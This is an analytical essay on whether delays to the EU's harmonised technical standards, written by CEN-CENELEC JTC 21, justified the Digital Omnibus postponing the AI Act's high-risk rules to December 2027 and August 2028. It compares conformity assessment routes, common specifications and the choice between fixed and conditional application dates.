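# Did missing harmonised standards justify delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules?

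## What harmonised standards do under the AI Act and how they fell behind

The EU's AI Act was due to apply its rules for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them by a year or more. A main reason it gave was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Supporters of the postponement argue that companies needed those standards to know what compliance would require. Critics reply that the standards were always voluntary, and some suspect that their lateness was a pretext for loosening the Act.

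The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, puts transparency duties on some systems and leaves most AI alone. Its most demanding rules apply to AI systems considered high-risk because of where or how people use them. These rules apply mostly to the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Under Articles 9 to 15, providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, inform the organisations that use the system, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which covers how the provider runs its own organisation.

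High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or biometrics, and the rules were originally due to apply to them on 2 August 2026. Annex I systems are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law already covers, such as medical devices, and their original date was 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In its second recital, the lawmakers blamed "the delayed preparation of standards", along with the late set-up of national authorities and assessment procedures, for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

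### From a request to a legal presumption

Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but leaves engineers to work out most of what that means in practice. A harmonised standard, which is a voluntary European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, fills in the detail. According to the catalogue preview in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard covers five kinds of weakness, including data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from) and inputs designed to make a model err. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect and respond to an attack. It also deals with testing and documentation, and an annex maps its clauses to the Act's requirements.

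Providers that follow such a standard benefit from the presumption of conformity in Article 40. Once the standard's reference is in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. In its public guidance, the European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to disprove conformity. A provider may take another route, but then it has to demonstrate conformity itself.

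A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request from the Commission. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies whose members are national standards organisations. They had already set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and its working groups write the drafts. Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. A finished draft, which carries the prefix "prEN", then goes to public Enquiry. National members have twelve weeks to vote and comment, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and 17 partner organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, can also comment. The committee normally revises the text in response to the comments, and members approve the final version in a Formal Vote. CEN and CENELEC then publish it as an "EN".

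A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission puts its reference in the Official Journal, which starts the presumption of conformity. The Commission must first assess the standard and be satisfied that it meets both the Act and the Commission's own request. A standard can therefore be on sale for months before it gives a provider any legal protection.

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, when suitable harmonised standards are missing and certain conditions hold. A missed deadline is one possible trigger. The Commission has not adopted any common specifications for the high-risk rules.

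Providers must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks before sale or use that a system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out this check itself, a procedure called internal control. In other cases, the check is done by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, whose own sector law already requires one.

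### Three years of missed dates

The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission replaced the request in June 2025 with an amended one, M/613, due in August 2025, and the two bodies missed that deadline too.

The second deadline was never realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for harmonised standards or supporting documents in ten areas by 31 August 2025, which left ten weeks. At that point the quality management draft, which eventually finished first, had not yet gone to Enquiry, and an Enquiry alone lasts longer than ten weeks. CEN and CENELEC had already reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The same decision gave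 them two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan and the finished standards were due at almost the same time.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before it went to Enquiry. If the Enquiry vote was positive, the draft would skip the Formal Vote, and comments from the Enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

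Some committee members protested. The boards called the arrangement temporary and stressed that the Enquiry would stay open to everyone. That answers only part of the objection. A national body could still point out a fault in a draft, but if the vote passed, the fault could stay in the published text until a revision. Even if everything went well, the emergency plan would have delivered the standards in the fourth quarter of 2026, which begins two months after the Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August. The boards adopted the plan a month before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus.

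The quality management draft, prEN 18286, entered Enquiry on 30 October 2025. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. On 19 November, during the meeting, the Commission presented the Omnibus in Brussels.

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, was "expected to follow soon" and went to Enquiry on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for that step, so the draft was almost fifteen months late. The cybersecurity draft entered Enquiry on the same day, just over eight months late by the same measure. The risk management delay is more serious because providers use that process to decide which dangers their systems pose and what to do about them.

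### Why the drafts were late

In its June 2025 decision, the Commission explained the delay by saying that the subject is "technically complex and novel". That is true, but a more specific difficulty is that these standards have to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The Commission asked for specifications that reduce risks to the rights in the EU Charter and, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods of testing. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it added that it would check whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. It is harder to write a reproducible test for whether a recruitment tool respects human dignity than for the strength of a cable, and the same general standard also has to cover credit scoring and border control.

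ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, already covered management systems for AI, but the Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its overall aims and its idea of risk differ from the Act's. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own quality management standard.

Another explanation for the delay is the late legal text. When the Commission made its first request, in May 2023, the Act was still a proposal, and the final version entered into force fourteen months later. The Commission then took almost eleven more months to update the request to match. Drafters had good reason to complain that they were working to changing requirements. But this explains the first missed deadline better than the later delays. Although the detailed requirements changed, the Commission noted in the amended request that the scope of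 the standards should stay as it was in 2023.

Seeking consensus also took time. CEN and CENELEC describe JTC 21 as having the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far, including industry, small firms, academics and civil society groups. The boards seem to have seen consensus-building as a bottleneck, because their October 2025 measures cut the number of people drafting and the number of votes.

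ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, is less forgiving and blames the delay on poor management and obfuscation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC also welcomed the quality management standard, to which its experts had contributed from the beginning. Some evidence supports its criticism. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope. These were basic matters to leave unsettled after almost two years of work. The problems are consistent with weak management, but also with a hard task and a legal text that had arrived late.

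The timetable may explain more of the delay than any of this. European standards take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The first request allowed 23 months. The comparison is rough because the average covers many kinds of standard, but a committee working at the usual pace from May 2023 would have finished in 2029. By that measure, JTC 21 has not been especially slow, and the Commission's dates were unrealistic from the start.

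### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders struggle to judge between these explanations because JTC 21 does not publish its agendas, minutes or experts' affiliations. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that the standards become part of EU law once the Commission endorses them, that a few large companies dominate the drafting, and that the Commission should apply transparency rules like those for its own expert groups. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

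The Commission answered in February 2026 that it did not hold the minutes or know the experts' employers, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It added that a draft has no legal effect before its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In response to the charge that industry dominated the work, it cited a questionnaire within JTC 21 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure is useful, but it does not show which experts write the drafts.

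Anjinho was only partly satisfied. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records that in April 2026 she wrote to the Commission's President that important issues remained, and asked for a meeting on how the Commission could legally require more openness. She closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures, and suggested how. Her office publicised the request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).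 The inquiry concerned openness and accountability, so it doesn't explain the delay.

### The position in December 2026

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274 published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. Some summaries do not separate the two dates; the Parliament's research service, for instance, gives October as the month of publication. The original date for Annex III systems, 2 August 2026, fell between the standard's adoption and the publication of its reference. Providers could by then buy EN 18286 and follow it, but no harmonised standard yet gave them a presumption of conformity under the Act.

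EN 18286 covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and it mainly supports Article 17, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. The requirements for the AI system itself, in Articles 9 to 15, depend on the other standards. The Parliament's researchers found all of those still in development on 21 October 2026. The table matches the ten requested areas with the main drafts that Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The planned dates come from iTeh's catalogue as of mid-2026.

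| Requested area | Main document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026; reference in the Official Journal 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
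| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (computer vision only) | In development |
| Robustness | No separate draft in Luxembourg's list | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Both planned dates fall after the fourth quarter of 2026, so the emergency target has slipped as well. The risk management draft is further from completion than its May start suggests. The Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments on it until 9 July, but in Germany a bilingual edition was open for comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the standard's planned publication date, so the Commission may have to extend the request again.

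EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If prEN 18228, the risk management standard, stays on schedule and the Commission works at the same speed, it would begin to give a presumption of conformity around the start of July 2027. That would leave providers of Annex III systems five months to use it before 2 December 2027.

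## Whether providers could have complied without the standards

The Act allowed most providers to meet the high-risk rules in August 2026 without a harmonised standard. They could decide for themselves how to meet the legal requirements and document the result. The two sides disagree about whether this was realistic. The answer depends largely on the type of system, because the Act lets some providers assess themselves only if they have followed the standards.

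### The case for waiting

Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, defended the delay before the European Parliament's civil liberties committee on 26 January 2026. According to Andrews's report for the privacy association IAPP, *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, she said the standards were not ready and the Omnibus would give the Commission time to work on "either guidelines or specification or standards". The purpose was legal certainty. A provider that must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy can pick a level and defend it, but it may not learn whether the authorities agree until the system is on sale.

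In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission said that companies lacked standards, guidance and compliance tools, and that member states were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies. It warned that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation, and added that the compliance burden falls disproportionately on smaller companies.

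Lawmakers accepted most of this. In recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they concluded that the likely rise in costs meant the original date was no longer justified. They also worried about uneven enforcement. Without a shared technical reference, one country's authority might accept a recruitment tool that another's would reject.

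Chamber of Progress, a US technology industry group, asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". Some governments went further and wanted to freeze parts of the Act, arguing that companies could not comply without clear technical benchmarks, according to *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, a report from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. In recital 40, the lawmakers made the weaker claim that standards and guidance were important to "facilitate compliance", which implies that compliance without them would be harder but not impossible.

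Even the cost claim rests on limited evidence. The Commission relied on consultations, including a panel of 106 small firms and a call for evidence that drew 513 responses. The consultations covered a whole package of digital laws, and they recorded what companies expected rather than what compliance cost them. The Commission prepared no impact assessment, saying that it had no policy options it could meaningfully compare, but it could have compared postponement with keeping the original date.

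Another argument for delay is that companies would pay twice, first for their own compliance system and again to adapt it once the standards arrived. This is plausible for a provider that later wants the presumption of conformity, but the standards are voluntary, so no provider has to switch, and test results and data records should remain useful to those that do. The August date also had little effect on systems already on sale, because Article 111 lets a provider keep selling a type of system it first marketed before the rules applied, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The date mattered most to providers planning a new or redesigned system.

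### The case for keeping the date

In its autumn 2025 response to the Commission's call for evidence, the consumer body ANEC (2025) wrote that harmonised standards "are not a precondition for legal obligations as they are voluntary tools". The duties are in the Act itself, and companies can already act on them. ANEC pointed out that companies are used to working under regulation while standards evolve, and said they should not wait for "prescriptive checklists" before taking responsibility. It argued that because AI already threatens safety and fundamental rights, protecting consumers matters far more than sparing companies the inconvenience of working without standards.

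ANEC has a direct interest in strong consumer protection, but it also helps write the standards and expected them to bring "clarity and consistency", so it was not dismissing them. Its legal point is sound for most providers, but its claim that the Act sets out "clear principles" is more doubtful.

Postponement also created uncertainty. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act as an adviser to the MEP Brando Benifei, told Andrews that companies were "scrambling" to work out which deadlines would hold. The Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Until then, providers that waited risked the delay not becoming law in time, so careful ones had to prepare for August anyway.

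### How far the legal text goes

Some of the duties are fairly concrete. Providers must draw up technical documentation, and Annex IV lists the minimum contents. They must also keep logs and set up a quality management system, whose elements are listed in Article 17. A competent compliance team could start on these without a standard, even if an authority later wanted more detail.

Other duties require providers to judge how much is enough. For example, Article 10 requires training data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". A company building a recruitment tool can check how many women or older applicants its data include, but the Act sets no figure for "sufficiently" and no acceptable gap between the tool's error rates for different groups. A standard could settle how to measure these things. It might not settle what result is acceptable, so some legal risk would probably remain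 even with every standard in place.

In recital 7 of the Omnibus, lawmakers accepted that the Act's definition of a "safety component" was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems were high-risk. This was a serious defect, because a manufacturer that cannot classify its system does not know whether the high-risk rules apply to it. Lawmakers fixed it by rewriting the definition. The technical standards would not have solved this problem, because they cover how to meet the requirements.

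The Commission's plans also suggest that the Act's text needed explanation. In November 2025 it listed about a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation, including guidance on the high-risk requirements, on providers' obligations and on what counts as a substantial modification of a system. This supports the claim that companies needed help, but it does not show that the help had to come from harmonised standards.

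### Three systems, three outcomes

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment (European Commission online guide, *Article 43*). The missing standards affect a recruitment tool, a biometric system and a regulated product very differently.

A company selling a recruitment tool assesses its own compliance through internal control, whether or not standards exist. The same is true for credit scoring, education and every other Annex III area except biometrics. Without standards, the company loses the presumption of conformity and has to explain its choices if an authority questions them. It may also spend more on lawyers and testing. But it doesn't need anyone's approval before it sells the tool, so for this large group of providers the missing standards affect only cost and legal risk.

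Who checks a facial recognition system also depends on the standards. If the company selling it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If neither exists, or if the company has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body. Where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

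The quality management standard, EN 18286, does not give biometric providers the option of internal control, because Article 43 refers to standards for the AI system itself. Several of those standards had not reached the Enquiry stage by late 2026, so internal control may still be unavailable to these providers on the new date of 2 December 2027.

Some manufacturers face a similar problem. Certain product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards for all the relevant safety requirements. When the product contains a high-risk AI system, Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Otherwise, it must use a third party. Makers of medical devices that already need a notified body don't have the option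 of self-assessment anyway, but the notified body's assessment must now cover the AI requirements too.

The Omnibus kept this condition. It added that classifying a product as high-risk does not by itself remove the manufacturer's choice of procedure, but this helps only once the necessary standards exist. It also moved machinery from this part of the system to its own sector's rules.

The missing standards therefore matter most for biometric systems and for products whose makers would otherwise assess themselves. The product rules were not due until 2 August 2027, so in August 2026 only biometric providers, one of eight groups in Annex III, faced a change in who had to assess their systems. A delay limited to them would have dealt with the most serious legal problem the missing standards caused that summer.

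### Were there enough notified bodies?

A provider that cannot use internal control can still complete the assessment through a notified body, if one is available. Otherwise, it cannot lawfully put the system on the market, and the governments' claim that compliance is impossible would be literally true for that provider.

Notified bodies were probably scarce. The Act's rules on designating them had applied since 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research, yet in November 2025 the Commission named delays in designation as one of its reasons for the Omnibus. It was still preparing guidance on the procedure. The Act also had no list of codes defining which AI systems each body may assess until the Omnibus added one, which includes separate codes for biometrics. The size of the shortage is hard to judge because the Commission's explanation of its proposal describes delays but does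 not give the number of bodies available.

Products had a partial solution, because Article 43 already allowed notified bodies designated under product law to assess the AI requirements too, provided they had passed certain checks on their independence and expertise. The Omnibus gives these bodies until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The lawmakers describe the arrangement in recital 18 as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the product rules apply in August 2028. But the article itself sets only a deadline for applications, so it is not clear that the bodies' powers lapse on that date.

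Article 43 has no equivalent stopgap for commercial biometric systems, which have no older product law to supply assessors. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, acts as the notified body. More private assessors would therefore not have helped a company selling facial recognition to the police if that authority was not ready.

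### Common specifications, the unused alternative

Common specifications would have addressed this problem. Article 43 allows them as an alternative to harmonised standards, so a biometric provider that applied them could have used internal control. They would also have given a recruitment company a presumption of conformity.

The Commission planned non-binding guidelines, rather than common specifications, in case the standards were still missing when the rules applied, according to documents seen by Euractiv and described by CADE. The guidelines were meant to clarify what companies had to do and to reduce pressure for another postponement. They could help the recruitment company, but they would not change the biometric provider's position, because guidelines do not count as common specifications under Article 43.

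CADE calls common specifications binding, and the Commission may have made its choice because it preferred something less binding. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because Article 41 lets a provider depart from common specifications if it justifies a solution that is at least equivalent.

The wording of Article 41 suggests another reason. Even after a missed deadline, the Commission can use the power only if it also expects no reference to a suitable harmonised standard to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC were promising standards by the end of 2026, and each new promise made that condition harder to meet, even though earlier promises had failed.

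Common specifications also posed practical difficulties. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns of an unresolved copyright problem and of fragmentation if the EU extends their use before it reforms standard-setting. These are general concerns, not findings about the AI Act. The Commission would also have had to write rules on the same difficult subjects that had delayed JTC 21, probably with help from many of the same experts. It might not have finished by August 2026, but it could have started with biometrics, where the need was greatest.

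### The late guidelines

The Commission was also late with work that did not depend on a standards body. Article 6 required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. It missed that date, saying it needed more time to incorporate feedback. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* counts this as the second missed deadline for the document. Caroli especially criticised this delay because the date had been in the law from the start.

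The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, less than eleven weeks before the high-risk rules were due to apply (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). The consultation ran until 23 June (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission left the requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers and of organisations using them, to later guidelines.

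The Commission's lateness supports the companies' complaint, because in the spring of 2026 a provider could be unsure both whether its system was covered and what the rules would require. It also weakens the Commission's position, since the Commission was asking for more time partly because it was late itself. The Omnibus gives the Commission further deadlines of 1 August 2027 for guidelines for makers of regulated products and 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale. The second date leaves providers of Annex III systems only three months before their rules apply.

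Guidance and simpler paperwork may help small firms more than technical standards would. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the very smallest. It also provides for a simplified documentation form for small and mid-sized firms. These measures address the cost argument without removing any requirement for the AI system itself. However, companies can't make full use of them until the Commission produces the form and the accompanying guidelines.

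### Reforming standard-setting

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to prevent similar delays. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could also use interim documents to support conformity while the full standards were being developed.

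That last idea would have helped with the AI Act, because a stable early text on risk management would have given providers something to build to long before the final vote. The promised faster process would have helped less. Even at the four-year average the Commission is aiming for, standards requested in May 2023 would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the original date for Annex III systems.

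The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposed Standardisation Regulation, so it may come too late for the present standards. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (December 2026), written with two other business groups, welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms. The same concern applies to the AI standards, because a standard written mainly around the resources of large companies could give a small provider certainty but cost too much for it to follow.

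### Late authorities as a second ground

The lawmakers also blamed delays in setting up national authorities, and in early 2026 several member states still had not designated their enforcement bodies, according to Digital Watch.

For a recruitment tool, a government's failure to appoint a regulator is a weak reason for delay. The provider can still manage risks, test its data and complete its internal assessment. It would have nobody to ask for advice, and enforcement would be uneven, so careful companies might bear costs that careless competitors avoided. But an early penalty is also less likely without a regulator. And if late appointments were enough to suspend the law, governments could postpone companies' duties by appointing regulators late.

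The argument for delay is much stronger where a public body has to act before a system can go on sale. Someone has to designate the notified bodies, and a market surveillance authority has to assess biometric systems meant for the police. If those institutions are missing, a provider can meet all its obligations under the Act and still be unable to sell its system lawfully. Delays in setting them up could therefore justify postponing the rules for these systems even if every standard had been ready, but they do not explain why recruitment and credit-scoring tools needed sixteen more months.

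## Whether application dates should depend on the standards

The sixteen-month delay was originally a maximum. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start once companies had the standards, or some substitute for them, with backstop dates in case that took too long. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the backstop dates.

### How the Commission's mechanism would have worked

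The European Commission proposed to change Article 113, which sets the Act's application dates. The high-risk rules would apply to Annex III systems six months, and to Annex I systems twelve months, after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Without a decision in time, the rules would apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

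Under recital 22 of the proposal, the measures could be common specifications or Commission guidelines as well as harmonised standards. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the rules' application with documents it had written itself, regardless of CEN and CENELEC's progress on the standards.

A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have started the rules on 1 September 2027 for Annex III systems and on 1 March 2028 for Annex I systems. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to Annex III systems, and one after 2 August 2027 would have made no difference to Annex I systems, because the backstop dates would have come first.

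| Date of the Commission's decision | Start for Annex III systems | Start for Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| After 2 August 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

For Annex III systems, some delay was unavoidable under this plan. To keep the August 2026 date, the Commission would have had to adopt its decision by 2 February 2026, when the Omnibus was still a proposal. If the final law had contained the mechanism, the rules could have started in late January 2027 at the earliest, six months after the law entered into force.

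### The case for the link

Supporters of tying the application dates to the standards thought the EU should deliver the technical standards it had promised companies before enforcing the rules. SME United, which represents small businesses, argued that small firms must first be able to rely on standards and practical guidance, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported aligning the dates with the standards. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place.

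Most providers could comply without standards, so for them the argument is about cost and legal risk. Niestadt reports that the Commission put the savings from the new timetable at between €68 million and €204 million. That estimate covers costs to businesses but not any harm the rules might have prevented during the delay.

Unlike a fixed postponement, the link also allowed an earlier start if work on the standards went well. Job applicants and borrowers might have had the Act's protection by September 2027, or sooner.

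An early start would have depended on what the Commission accepted as "adequate". Most of the standards were still unfinished in late 2026, so if the Commission had waited for the full set, the Annex III rules would probably have started on the backstop date anyway. They could have started earlier only if the Commission had settled for guidelines, common specifications or an incomplete set of standards.

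### The case against the link

Under the Commission's plan, a company could not have known its deadline until the Commission acted. Suppose a firm was deciding in January 2027 whether to launch a credit-scoring tool that October. The rules would apply at launch if the Commission adopted its decision in March, but not if it waited until June. A careful firm would prepare for the earlier date and gain little from the delay, while a less careful one could put off preparing in the hope of a late decision.

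The plan also gave the Commission a lot of discretion. The proposed Article 113 did not define "adequate", set a deadline for the decision or require anyone else's agreement. The Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines were good enough, probably while companies pressed it for more time. National authorities, which do much of the enforcement, would have had no formal say.

Another objection is that some companies could benefit from delaying the standards. Companies send experts to JTC 21, and some of those companies will have to comply with the rules. If the application date depends on when the standards are finished, a company that would rather wait has a reason to prolong the discussion. The known causes of JTC 21's delay are more ordinary, and the backstop limited what anyone could gain by stalling. The version that Connect Europe and GSMA wanted would have been riskier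 because it had no backstop, which would have let private standards bodies determine when a public law took effect.

Fixed dates remove this incentive only if companies believe the dates will hold. Lawmakers have already moved them once because the standards were late, so a company could reasonably hope they will do it again.

### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Both rejected the conditional mechanism. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* lists the fixed dates among the points on which the two institutions were already converging when negotiations began. The negotiators' four-column text of 8 May, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Commission's proposal, the two mandates and the draft agreement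 side by side. The same two dates appear in all four columns, so the negotiators did not have to reconcile different dates.

The governments' reasons are in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects written comments from 21 member states. Most of those that commented on the timetable wanted certainty, and Ireland called fixed extensions essential for that. Estonia supported a delay because the standards were late, but wanted deadlines to be "clear and fixed, rather than flexible". Denmark and Sweden also backed definite dates.

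Germany's comments are the most useful because Germany accepted much of the Commission's reasoning. It called timely support measures "indispensable" and said the proposal went in the right direction in principle. But it thought a flexible date would add complexity and prolong uncertainty, and that companies could prepare properly only for a fixed one. If the flexible date was kept, Germany wanted clear criteria for what counted as "adequate" and a stronger role for member states and the AI Board, where they are represented.

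Business groups were divided. According to Niestadt, the technology industry association CCIA Europe thought the delay necessary but proposed fixed deadlines, on the same dates that became law. Like SME United, it wanted more time, but it wanted a predictable start date.

Lawmakers could also have set fixed dates with a shorter delay. Germany preferred twelve extra months for both groups, which would have started the Annex III rules on 2 August 2027, four months earlier than under the final law. Austria wanted the requirements to apply on time and only the penalties to be delayed. In the meantime, authorities could have given guidance or asked companies to correct problems. Poland suggested a similar split for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

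Austria's idea of suspending fines answers the complaint about legal uncertainty well, because a company that misjudged an unclear requirement would have had to correct its mistake before it faced a fine. It would have helped biometric providers much less, because they would still have lacked a notified body.

### What the fixed dates changed

In the final law, the European Union fixed the start of the high-risk rules at the two backstop dates in the Commission's proposal, a delay of sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve months for Annex I systems. These were the longest delays the proposal allowed. The rules would start on those dates even if CEN and CENELEC finished every standard in early 2027.

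The high-risk rules will start even if the standards are still missing, unless lawmakers change the dates again. The Commission's backstop would have had the same effect, so under both versions companies might eventually have to comply without standards. This is hard to reconcile with the main reason for the delay. If missing standards made it unjustifiable to apply the rules in August 2026, they could make it unjustifiable in December 2027 too. The best reply is that companies will have had longer to prepare by then, and will probably have more guidance.

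Lawmakers wrote in recital 40 that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". Estonia had asked for firmer wording, under which the Commission "must" provide standards, common specifications and guidelines before the new deadlines. Denmark wanted guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Neither demand appears in the amended Article 113, and a recital does not create a binding duty by itself, so companies will bear the consequences if the support measures are late again.

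Denmark also pointed out that the draft postponed whole sections of the Act, including Article 6(5), and so would have excused the Commission for its overdue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The final law exempts Article 6(5) from the postponement.

Some critics thought the delay achieved too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" with the Omnibus. That describes the dates fairly, but the delay may be permanent for some systems launched during the extra time.

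### Systems that may never have to comply

The exemption in Article 111(2) for unchanged systems already on sale is easy to obtain. Lawmakers explained in recital 39 of the Omnibus that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, it can keep selling other units after the start date without new obligations or certification.

If a company launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and signs up one private employer, it can sell the same tool to hundreds more after 2 December without meeting the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality or human oversight. A competitor that launches a nearly identical tool in January 2028 has to meet all of them. Under the original timetable, the rules would have covered both tools because both arrived after 2 August 2026. The exemption also covers employers that use the older tool, since Article 111(2) applies to "operators",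 which include users as well as providers.

The postponement added to the exempt group Annex III systems launched during the extra sixteen months and Annex I systems launched during the extra twelve. It also gave providers a reason to launch before the deadline, although the Commission's mechanism would have given them at least six months' notice to do the same.

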